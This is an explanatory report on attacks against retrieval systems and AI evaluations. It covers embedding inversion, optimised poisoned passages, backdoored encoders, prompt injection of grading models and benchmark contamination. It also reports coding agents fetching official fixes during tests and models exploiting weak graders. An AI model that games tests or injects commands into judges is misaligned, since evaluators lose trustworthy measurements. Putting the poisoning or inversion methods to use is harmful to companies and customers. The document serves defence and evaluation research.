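Vec2Text also recovered some real leaked passwords from their embeddings, even though passwords give a model little meaning to work with. From ada-002 vectors, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. It recovered none from GTR vectors. Even the 4% rate is a concern because customers paste passwords into support tickets.

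#### Current encoders

Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about as long as "My left earbud gets hot when charging. Is it safe to keep using it?" For each kind of text, the table gives the share of 800 texts that they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

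| Kind of text | GTR | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are lower than the original 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and followed one version at a time. An attacker who spent more time would probably do better. Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which an attacker could rent.

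The health-related texts were not patient records, and many may follow set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a model can partly predict without the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run a comparison without the vectors, so their results don't show how much this contributed. It is unlikely to explain most of the 47.4%, since without the vector the model would have no information about which disease to name. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

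None of these Vec2Text tests used texts much longer than 128 tokens, and a passage in a retrieval corpus often has several hundred. Even at 128 tokens, Morris and colleagues' reconstructions of news articles scored only 14.5 on BLEU. The headphone company's long help pages are therefore hard to reconstruct, and they are public anyway. Customers' short questions are much more exposed, for instance if the company stores the questions' vectors to recognise repeats.

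### Attacks that need fewer examples

Vec2Text needs millions of training examples from the victim's encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods that need far fewer. In ALGEN, the attacker trains a text generator for their own encoder, then learns a simple conversion from the victim's vectors to that encoder's. In Zero2Text, an ordinary language model writes candidate sentences, so the attacker doesn't need to train a generator. The attacker sends some of these sentences to the victim's encoder to learn a conversion from their own encoder's vectors to the victim's.

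The conversion in Zero2Text is a matrix W. If aᵢ is a sentence's vector from the attacker's encoder and vᵢ is its vector from the victim's, the attacker chooses the W that minimises

Σ ‖W aᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps W from fitting a few examples too closely. As the attacker gets more pairs, they update W and use it to judge which candidates lie nearest the stolen vector. Zero2Text needs no leaked texts, but both methods need access to the victim's encoder.

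#### When the encoder is unknown

An attacker who steals vectors may not know which encoder produced them, or may be unable to use it because the company trained its own. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this does not reliably protect the vectors. Its method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. The attacker needs a large set of stolen vectors, a different encoder that they can use freely, and a rough idea of the content, such as that it is English text, but no examples of the same text in both spaces.

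Translation is possible because different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Refunds lie near returns and far from Bluetooth in both spaces, even if the individual numbers have nothing in common. Jha and colleagues train a translator F from the unknown space to the known one, and a translator G back again, with three main requirements:

- **Resemblance:** a further network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translators learn to defeat it.
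- **Return:** translating a vector u there and back should restore it, so G(F(u)) ≈ u.
- **Arrangement:** similar texts should stay similar, so F(uᵢ) · F(uⱼ) ≈ uᵢ · uⱼ.

They tested the translations by checking whether each one lay closest to the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. With a million vectors from each text encoder, the correct vector was closest for 82% to 100% of Wikipedia-based texts, depending on the pair of encoders. The table shows the results for one pair when the attacker had fewer vectors from the unknown encoder.

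| Vectors from the unknown encoder | Correct match ranked first | Average rank of the correct match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 81% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.7 |

vec2vec would therefore be almost useless to a thief who stole the vectors of 2,000 help passages, but a firm hosting millions of tickets for many companies would be a good target. The method also performed worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranked first ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of encoders. Training was also unstable, so the researchers had to run it several times and select the best result.

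Translated vectors revealed subjects and fragments rather than whole texts. Jha and colleagues ran an inversion method on the translated vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about 80% of the emails. One email began "The following expense report is ready for approval", and the reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. Revealing some information is a much looser standard than recovering a text word for word, but a competitor could still use such fragments to learn which products a company's customers complain about.

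*mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the competing networks with a simpler procedure. It finds likely matches from the shape of each collection, averages several neighbours because no exact counterparts exist, and fits a linear map between the two spaces.

A thief may not need either method, because many companies use one of a few popular encoders, and the number of dimensions in the vectors narrows down which one.

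### One passage near many questions

An attacker can manipulate the search without stealing any vectors, by planting text that the encoder places where the attacker wants it in the embedding space. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker had to predict each question, but Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, design a passage to match questions about a whole subject.

The attacker collects a sample Q of questions on the subject and looks for a passage p that is similar to all of them on average. If E gives a text's vector, the average dot product equals the dot product with the average question:

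(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(p) = q̄ · E(p), where q̄ = (1/|Q|) Σ E(q)

So the attacker has a single target, q̄, regardless of the number of questions or the rest of the corpus. The method, GASLITE, adds 100 tokens of arbitrary text to the attacker's message. It then repeatedly replaces these tokens, using the encoder's gradients to move the passage's embedding closer to q̄. An attacker who can plant ten passages divides the questions into ten groups and aims one passage at each group. Each passage's embedding resembles a hub, a vector close to unusually many others.

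Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine encoders on a corpus of 8.8 million passages. When they targeted a single known question, their passage came first every time. When they targeted a subject with ten passages, at least one reached the top ten for an average of more than half of the unseen questions with six of the nine encoders. Targeting every subject at once was much harder, and with most encoders even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of general questions.

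The researchers also invented a phone brand and tried to promote it against real ones. When they added ten plain copies of its advertisement, none reached the top ten search results for questions about buying a phone. Ten optimised versions put the brand in the top ten for 76.2% of the questions. The iPhone appeared there for 75.0%, with about 115,000 passages mentioning it. A rival headphone seller could do the same in a shared product forum.

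Such passages can also survive ordinary processing. Ben-Tov and Sharif hid ten of them in the Harry Potter books and loaded the books into OpenWebUI, a chat program that does its own splitting of documents into chunks. At least one planted passage reached the top three for 65% of questions about Harry, compared with 5% when they planted the message without the optimised text.

#### Why some encoders are easier to fool

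Encoders that rank by the dot product were generally more vulnerable, because an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer, as with the charging guide in the table. With Contriever, an encoder that many earlier studies used, a single passage reached the top ten for every question on each subject. Results from Contriever alone therefore exaggerate the danger to other systems.

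Among encoders that use cosine similarity, the attack tended to work better where unrelated texts had similar vectors. If the vectors of all questions lie in a narrow region, one passage's vector can be close to many of them. The pattern is a correlation across a few encoders, so it doesn't prove that spreading the vectors out would stop the attack.

GASLITE needs the encoder's parameters, which are public for open encoders. A company that uses a closed encoder is harder to attack this way, although an attacker could optimise the text on a similar open encoder and hope it also works on the closed one.

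#### Filters and keyword search

The added tokens usually read like nonsense, so a filter for improbable text removes the basic version of GASLITE. When Ben-Tov and Sharif made the attack favour more natural wording, it kept most of its success after filtering. A filter for unusually long vectors worked better. When the researchers adapted the attack to keep its vectors short, it reached the top ten results for only 9.6% of questions with one encoder that uses the dot product.

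Another defence is to combine the vector search with a keyword search. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them:

score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The attack in these tests plants two documents that work together, and it succeeds only if both rank in the top five results. In a corpus of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, it succeeded in 38% of 50 attempts with vector search alone and in none with the combined search. When Thornton optimised the documents for keywords as well, 20% to 44% of attempts succeeded, though on a smaller sample of the corpus.

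On Wikipedia articles, the planted documents reached the top results of the combined search in all 25 trials. Thornton reports 0% success there only because the study's definition of success required the documents to stay hidden for ordinary questions, and they didn't. That wouldn't matter to an attacker who wants to reach as many customers as possible. Thornton also used an optimiser similar to one that GASLITE outperformed in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, so a stronger attack might do better. Still, many builders already use combined search because it finds better results, so they get this protection without losing search quality.

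### A backdoored encoder

An attacker can also tamper with the encoder. Suppose the headphone company fine-tunes an open encoder on pairs of customer questions and useful passages. A contributor supplies pairs in which questions containing an unusual product name are matched with passages about a rival's products. The encoder learns to place any question containing that name near passages about the rival's products, and it behaves normally on all other questions.

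Xu and colleagues describe several versions of this attack. *Backdoored Retrievers* plants the association during fine-tuning, and *TrojanRAG* combines a compromised encoder with poisoned passages. *Your RAG is Unfair* plants a demographic bias in an encoder that others may reuse. There is little research on this route. Only five of the attacks in the survey act mainly on the query, the ranking or the encoder, while far more poison the corpus.

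A backdoored encoder is harder to repair than a corpus with planted passages. Deleting bad passages leaves the association in place, and recomputing the vectors with the same encoder reproduces the fault. The company has to replace the encoder and embed everything again, because vectors from two encoders aren't comparable. It can check for a backdoor beforehand by running the same questions through a second, unrelated encoder and examining any whose results differ sharply, but this is unlikely to reveal a trigger that nobody thinks to test.

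### Editing the stored vectors

Someone with write access to the vector database can skip the encoder and change the stored vectors directly. They could move the returns policy's vector far from any question about returns, so that the assistant never finds the policy. They could also put the vector of an outdated page with a shorter returns period in its place. A reviewer reading the pages would find nothing new or altered.

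Ben-Tov and Sharif's work gives the best indication of how much an attacker gains from direct access to the vectors. They simulated an ideal attack by inserting the average question vectors, which real text may be unable to match exactly. GASLITE's passages achieved most of that attack's success. Direct access therefore adds little for an attacker who can already plant optimised text, except that it leaves no strange text for a filter to catch.

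The company can detect such edits by embedding its passages again and comparing the new vectors with the stored ones. If neither the text nor the encoder has changed, an unedited vector and its new version should have a similarity very close to 1. The check needs a trusted copy of the text, since an attacker who can edit the vectors may also be able to edit the text stored beside them.

### Several customers in one index

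A hosting firm may keep passages from many companies in one database and label each passage with its owner's name. Every search must then include a condition that limits results to one owner. If a programmer forgets the condition in one search, it returns the closest passages from any company, and a customer of the headphone company might receive part of another shop's complaint file.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers this danger in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry also covers inversion, poisoned documents and unintended changes in a model's tone. OWASP recommends databases that check permissions, strict partitions between groups of users and tamper-proof logs of what each search retrieved. The advice is sensible, but the entry has no figures on how often such leaks happen. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates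 top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the category ranks ninth in the 2026 list, one place lower than in 2025.

A missing condition would also let planted text spread between shops that share an index. A hub-like passage in one shop's forum could appear in every other shop's answers.

If each company has its own index, keeping their data apart no longer depends on one filter condition in the software. A search of a company's own index should return the same passages as a correctly filtered search of the shared one. The hosting firm has to run and update many indexes instead of one, which costs more. Separate indexes also limit how much a thief can take, but only if each has its own password or key.

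### Can a company disguise its vectors?

#### Noise and rounding

The simplest disguise is to add a little random noise to each vector:

φ′(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and λ sets the amount of noise. With λ = 0.01, Morris and colleagues found that search quality fell by about 2%, while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. With that much noise, a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers still has a similarity of about 0.96 to the original. The noisy vector is close enough to find the right passage, but the noise obscures the details that Vec2Text needs to choose the exact words. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern.

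But the attacker in those tests didn't try to remove the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a method that learns to remove the noise without seeing any clean vectors, then reconstructs the text. Noise also protects less if the company embeds the same ticket repeatedly with new noise each time, because a thief who averaged 25 copies would cut the noise to a fifth.

Seputis and colleagues also tried rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits, which companies already do to save space. On one collection, the reconstruction score fell from 63.1 to 20.7, while search quality barely fell, from 0.246 to 0.245 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On short questions from the website Quora, the reconstruction score fell less, from 35.9 to 27.3.

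Those results probably overstate the protection from rounding, because the inversion model was trained on unrounded vectors and an attacker could train a new one on rounded vectors. A rounded vector of 768 numbers at 8 bits each can still hold 6,144 bits, far more than the about 476 bits needed to specify any 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000.

#### Secret transformations

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions a defence that multiplies every vector by a secret number. This preserves cosine rankings but gives little protection, because multiplying by a positive number changes only a vector's length, not its direction. A thief can scale every vector back to length 1 and run the inversion as usual.

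A secret rotation R would disguise the direction as well. It preserves the search exactly, because (Rq) · (Rd) = q · d for every question and passage. But someone who knows enough texts and their rotated vectors can solve for R with ordinary algebra. For vectors of 768 numbers, 768 suitable pairs are enough. A customer who wrote hundreds of tickets and then stole the database might have enough pairs. A thief with no pairs but tens of thousands of rotated vectors could treat them as the output of an unknown encoder and try vec2vec.

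#### Encryption

Ordinary encryption fully protects the vectors on a stolen disk or backup if the thief doesn't have the key, and it doesn't change how search results are ranked. But the database must decrypt the vectors to compare them, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect them from someone who controls the running system or logs in with a valid account. Special forms of encryption let a server compare vectors without decrypting them. These could hide the vectors even from the hosting firm, but they need far more computation per search, which is a serious drawback when a customer is waiting for an answer.

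#### Treating a vector like its text

Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same precautions as the raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend access and retention rules that suit the source. Neither measure makes the search worse. If the headphone company followed this advice, it would let only people who may read a ticket read its vector, and when it deleted a ticket, it would also delete the vector from the index, the backups and any saved results. It also couldn't send customers' vectors to an analytics firm and call them anonymous.

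The company can reduce the damage from a theft by removing names, phone numbers and passwords before it embeds a ticket. No inversion method can recover Dana's number if the encoder never received it, and the assistant can still find complaints about overheating earbuds without the number.

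## Evaluation data that leaks or is tampered with

Altering a help page or a stored vector changes what the support assistant tells customers. Altering its test questions changes none of its answers, but it can decide whether the headphone company releases the assistant and which provider's model it uses. AI developers promote new models with benchmark scores, and companies use the same scores to choose tools, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Benchmarks also have a growing role in regulation, according to a review of about 100 studies by Fernandez-Llorca (2025), *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

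A score can mislead because of an accident, a dishonest developer, an edited test or a corrupted grader.

| What goes wrong | Who causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Nobody on purpose | The company posts its test questions on a public website, and a crawler collects them for next year's models |
| Deliberate training on a test | The model's developer | A small AI firm fine-tunes its model on a public customer-service benchmark, then advertises the score |
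| Tampering with questions or answers | Anyone who can edit the test files | An employee deletes the questions the assistant gets wrong |
| Manipulation of graders or votes | Whoever supplies the answers or casts the votes | An answer includes a command telling the grading model to award full marks |

### How much contamination adds to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a test's questions and gets a share m of those right. If its accuracy on questions it has never seen is a, then

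score = c × m + (1 − c) × a

With 20% of the questions memorised, 95% accuracy on those and a true accuracy of 60%, the score is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.19 + 0.48 = 0.67, or 67%

A clean model that scores 65% is better than this one but ranks below it. The gain from contamination is c × (m − a), so weak models benefit most:

| True accuracy | Score with 20% memorised | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
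| 30% | 43% | 13 |
| 60% | 67% | 7 |
| 90% | 91% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the memorised questions are no easier than the others. Anyone who knew c and m could calculate the true accuracy from the score, but outsiders rarely know either.

### Looking for leaked questions

A provider can search its training corpus for long runs of words, such as 13 in a row, that also occur in a test. The search misses paraphrases and translations, and it flags questions that quote a famous passage, even if the corpus contains the passage but not the question. Outsiders can't run the search on a corpus the provider keeps secret.

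Some benchmark developers put a canary string, a long sequence of random characters, in every file of a test. Model providers can then remove any document that contains the string from their training data, and a tester can ask a finished model to complete it. A model that supplies 32 random characters correctly has almost certainly trained on them. But someone who copies the questions to a forum may leave the string out, and a model could have learned the string from a page that discusses it without the questions.

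Another approach is to rewrite the questions with different names, numbers or wording. If a model scores 90% on the originals and 70% on the rewritten versions, it has probably memorised some of the originals, although the rewriting may also have made the questions harder. A small gap doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the original questions, because a model that has memorised the method of solution can apply it to new numbers.

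The most direct method is to write questions after the model's training data ends. *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic asked its models about 21 software bugs without showing them any code. Ten of the bugs became public by the end of 2024 and the other 11 later. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the older bugs and at most one of the newer ones. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often, so those three are weak evidence of real recall.

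The models then had to find the bugs in the source code. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21. It found 10 of the 12 that at least one model had recalled (83%) and five of the nine that none had (56%). Memory could explain the difference, but the bugs that newer models remember may simply be easier to find. Opus 4.5 had recalled none of the bugs, yet it found four of the 12 and only one of the nine.

Old and new questions often differ in difficulty like this, which makes a gap in scores between them hard to interpret. Once someone publishes the new questions, the next crawl can also collect them.

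### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair software, is the best-documented case of a major benchmark losing its value. Each task comes from a problem that developers reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a repair. Two sets of hidden tests then check the repair. The old code fails the first set, which a correct repair should pass. The second set checks whether the repair has broken anything else. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and select 500.

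In June 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) called the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The first reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorised. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of some tasks. For one task, Gemini supplied the description and the complete fix when given only the identification number. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorised, so nobody can use the examples to correct the scores.

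The second reason is that many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem report, so a correct repair could still fail.

Flawed tests increase the advantage of memorization, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them correctly identified the software release that had introduced a feature that the tests required but the report didn't mention. A score that depends on such knowledge is a poor guide to how well a model repairs unfamiliar code, even though knowing a program's history is useful to a programmer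 and training on public code will always provide some of it.

#### How many tasks were flawed?

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in an AI coding benchmark, chosen because a model struggled with them, and found that at least 82 (59.4%) were flawed. Those 82 are about 16% of the full benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4% as a share of all the benchmark's tasks.

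Even 16% is higher than the 5% to 10% error rate estimated by the research group Epoch AI. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labelled the benchmark "Flawed", though the page doesn't discuss OpenAI's reasons. According to the page, Epoch tries to prevent cheating by blocking internet access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. These precautions stop a model from looking up an answer but not from recalling one it has memorised.

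Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% on September 1, 2026, by Claude Opus 5, or 485 of the 500 tasks. If 82 tasks are flawed, only 418 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the original fixes or guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too severe. It's impossible to tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and that is a good reason to stop using it to compare models. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because scores had reached the top of the scale.

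#### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark in which its checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. By July 2026, it had audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

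OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. Its criticism is still convincing because it published specific examples and anyone can examine the tasks.

### Agents that look up the answers

An agent can find answers during a test even if it hasn't memorised them. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers gave coding agents 112 real security bugs to repair. One agent searched the web and fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another found an earlier related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line. A third read a settings file that pointed to the correct answer.

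The researchers thought it was reasonable for an agent to search the project's history, since a human developer would do the same. An agent that does this may be good at its job, but the test no longer measures whether it can work out a fix.

Such shortcuts can change a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. When the firm replaced it with another test, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The new ranking doesn't show which agents had copied solutions, because the two tests also differ in other ways.

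Blocking the internet prevents most lookups but makes a test less realistic for agents whose work involves searching the web. If an evaluator allows web access, the agent may find the original dataset or a page that repeats part of it. Epoch AI also describes this risk in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The evaluator can record every page the agent opens and discard the tasks where it found the solution.

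The headphone company could make this mistake even if its assistant can't access the web. If the company saves its reference answers in a shared folder that the assistant's software indexes, the assistant may retrieve them along with the help pages. It would then score nearly 100% on the test without serving customers any better.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

In the Northwestern study, the newest Claude model stopped the program from crashing in about 90% of cases, but its repairs passed the project maintainers' own tests in only about 61%. Many benchmarks for security repairs check only for the crash. An agent can pass such a check by blocking the input that causes the crash and leaving the underlying flaw in place. A company that trusted the 90% figure would believe it had fixed bugs that attackers could still exploit.

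The same researchers reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets for this kind of work and listed nine common pitfalls. Each of the five benchmarks built for AI agents had at least one. The researchers' own set-up also rejected a correct repair because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file.

Graders can also miss problems that short tests don't cover. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three software projects to review repairs that SWE-bench Verified's automatic grader had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the label human reviewers gave most often to 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

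All of these faults can occur even when the model is honest. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so a developer who trains a model against a weak grader may teach it to exploit the grader's gaps. Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026. That month, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which is based on a board game.

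#### One answer to every question

Evaluators often use a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions. This judge reads text written by the model it is grading, so it is exposed to prompt injection, just like an assistant that reads a support ticket from a stranger.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, a 2024 paper by Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues, tested a "null model", a program that gave the same answer to every question. The answer addressed none of the questions, but it imitated the layout of the instructions given to the model judging it, which confused the judge about what it was supposed to compare. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark at the time, the GPT-4 judge preferred this answer to a real model's answers 86.5% of the time, after a correction for length. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text were not enough to stop the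 attack.

Developers have since trained models to resist commands in the text they read, which should make newer judges harder to fool. But most published measurements of that progress concern agents, and even the best models sometimes fail. Evaluators can add simpler protections, such as software that rejects a set of identical answers before the judge reads them, although an attacker could vary the wording. They can also give the judge a reference answer for each question, include a few worthless answers as a control, and fix the judge if any of those gets a high mark.

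Some tests avoid the problem by using human graders. Trained reviewers grade the work in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Human grading costs far more than grading by a model, so the headphone company might use a model to grade every answer and have an employee check a random 10%.

### Rankings based on votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena calculates each model's rating from all the votes, using the same formula that a reward model uses to turn raters' choices into scores.

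Visitors constantly write new prompts, so nobody can memorise the test in advance. But a provider can influence its rating by choosing what to submit, and a stranger can influence it by voting.

#### Picking the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that Arena let some providers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

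Chance alone gives such a provider an advantage. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and the limited number of votes makes each measured rating vary around the true one with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of a high score is deserved.

Popular providers' models also appeared in more comparisons, which gave those providers more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they trained a model with different amounts of it and tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from Arena. The model's win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. This is a milder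 form of training on the test, since the model learns what Arena's visitors ask and like without seeing the exact questions.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of those models unusually rarely. They disclosed this in the paper. It is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't refute them.

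#### The operators' reply

Arena's operators rejected the conclusions. According to The Decoder, they argued that the rankings reflect millions of real preferences and that testing before release helps developers build models people like. They also said that Arena publishes a score only for the model the provider releases.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that this reply ignored the problem of choosing the best of many scores. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did address it. LMArena said that votes cast after a model's release quickly remove the bias from selection. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to state openly that every provider may test several versions, and to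 mark retired models clearly.

Arena is right that new votes correct for luck. If the selected version's rating was 20 points too high by chance, they will bring it down. They won't lower the rating of a version that Meta chose because its chatty style pleases Arena's visitors, though a customer-support company may have no use for that style. Arena's answer also depends on the public using the same version as the voters. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the Llama 4 Maverick model that reached second place may have differed slightly from the released one, because Meta had optimised the ranked model for conversation.

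Arena kept its pre-release testing service. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the results of every private test, which would let readers judge how much selection affected a score.

#### Buying a place with votes

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker who wants to raise one model's rating has to recognise its answers. The attacker can do this from the model's habits, or by asking a question that only that model would answer in a particular way. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated in an offline simulation that about 1,000 votes could change the ranking if Arena had no defences against bots.

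If 129 models are paired at random, each appears in about 1.6% of comparisons (2/129), so an attacker who waits for one model to appear would need some 64,500 comparisons to cast 1,000 votes on it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a faster method that uses every comparison. Arena calculates all the ratings together, so a vote against a close rival can raise the attacker's model in the ranking even when that model isn't in the comparison. In tests on a copy of about 1.7 million historical votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

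Both studies used simulations, so they don't show that anyone has rigged Arena's real votes. Arena's developers worked with the first group on defences, including logins and tests that distinguish people from bots. The researchers expect these to make an attack much more expensive. The second group tested several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. A company choosing a model should ignore small differences in rank, because a few hundred votes, honest or not, can reverse them.

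### A fault that the company's own test hides

The headphone company's internal test is easier to corrupt than a public leaderboard because fewer people look at it. Suppose the test has 200 questions, and the company releases a new version of the assistant only if it gets at least 98% right. False forum posts have taught the assistant to say that customers can't return opened earbuds. It gets all ten questions about such returns wrong and the rest right, so it scores 95%, which is too low for release.

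Someone who wants the release to go ahead could delete eight of the ten questions, which would raise the score to 190 out of 192, or 99%. Or they could change the reference answers to match the false posts, which would raise it to 100%. If the company then removed the false posts, the assistant's correct answers would score only 95%, and the staff might conclude that removing the posts had broken something.

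An employee can cause this by accident. If they copy the reference answers from a help page that an attacker has altered, the test contains the same error as the page and can't detect it. The same happens if the employee has the assistant draft its own reference answers. For refunds, warranties and safety, the company should take the reference answers from a source that the assistant doesn't search, such as the signed policy document.

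#### Why an honest test can miss a backdoor

A test with correct answers can still miss a backdoor, because it measures behaviour only on the questions it contains. If a trigger occurs in a share p of customers' questions, the chance that a random test of n questions includes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of 200 questions has about a 2% chance of including a phrase that appears in one question in 10,000. An attacker can make that chance practically zero by using an invented, meaningless product code as the trigger. Adding another thousand ordinary questions would barely help, and a high score on them can't be used to tell whether the model has a trigger, since a poisoned model can do about as well as a clean one on standard tests.

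The company can add questions that contain odd codes, unusual formatting and rare product names, and compare the answers with those to plain versions of the same questions. This catches only triggers that resemble ones the testers thought of, so the company shouldn't give the assistant more power over refunds just because it gets a good test score.

### Protecting the test files

A company can detect deleted questions or edited answers in its internal test by recording a hash of the files, as the maintainers of some image datasets do. Someone who edits the test could also replace the hash, so the company needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone outside the team that builds the assistant should hold that key.

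A signature proves that the test hasn't changed since that person approved it, but not that the answers were right, so the signer has to read the changes. The company should also sign the grader's instructions and the pass mark, because lowering the mark from 98% to 95% would hide the earbuds fault just as well as deleting questions. When a score changes, staff can run the old and new versions of the assistant on the same signed test to find out whether the assistant or the test changed.

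### Independent graders

A developer that tests its own model can choose the settings and decide which results to publish. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran a set of current models itself. Willison welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the results didn't come from the companies selling the models.

An independent grader's score can still be inexact. According to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's analysis, changing the software that runs the agent moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points. The choice of hosting company mattered even more, with the open model GLM-4.6 scoring around 80% on a science test through some hosts and below 40% through others. In the Northwestern study, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on some bugs by 20 points. Slightly different settings can therefore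 shift an honest grader's score by more than the seven points that contamination added in the worked example. Graders should publish their settings, and buyers should compare only scores from the same set-up.

A customer support employee who had no part in building the headphone company's assistant can grade a sample of its answers, so the company doesn't need to hire an outside firm for every update. If a model grades the rest, it should come from a different provider than the assistant's model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

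### Private tests and what secrecy costs

The best protection against contamination is to keep the questions off the web. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the software company Snowflake, describes a private test of 65 tasks that the company built from changes its engineers had made. Each task had to pass 11 automatic checks and a review for ways to cheat. Such a test is also more relevant to a buyer than a public one, because it measures the work the buyer needs done.

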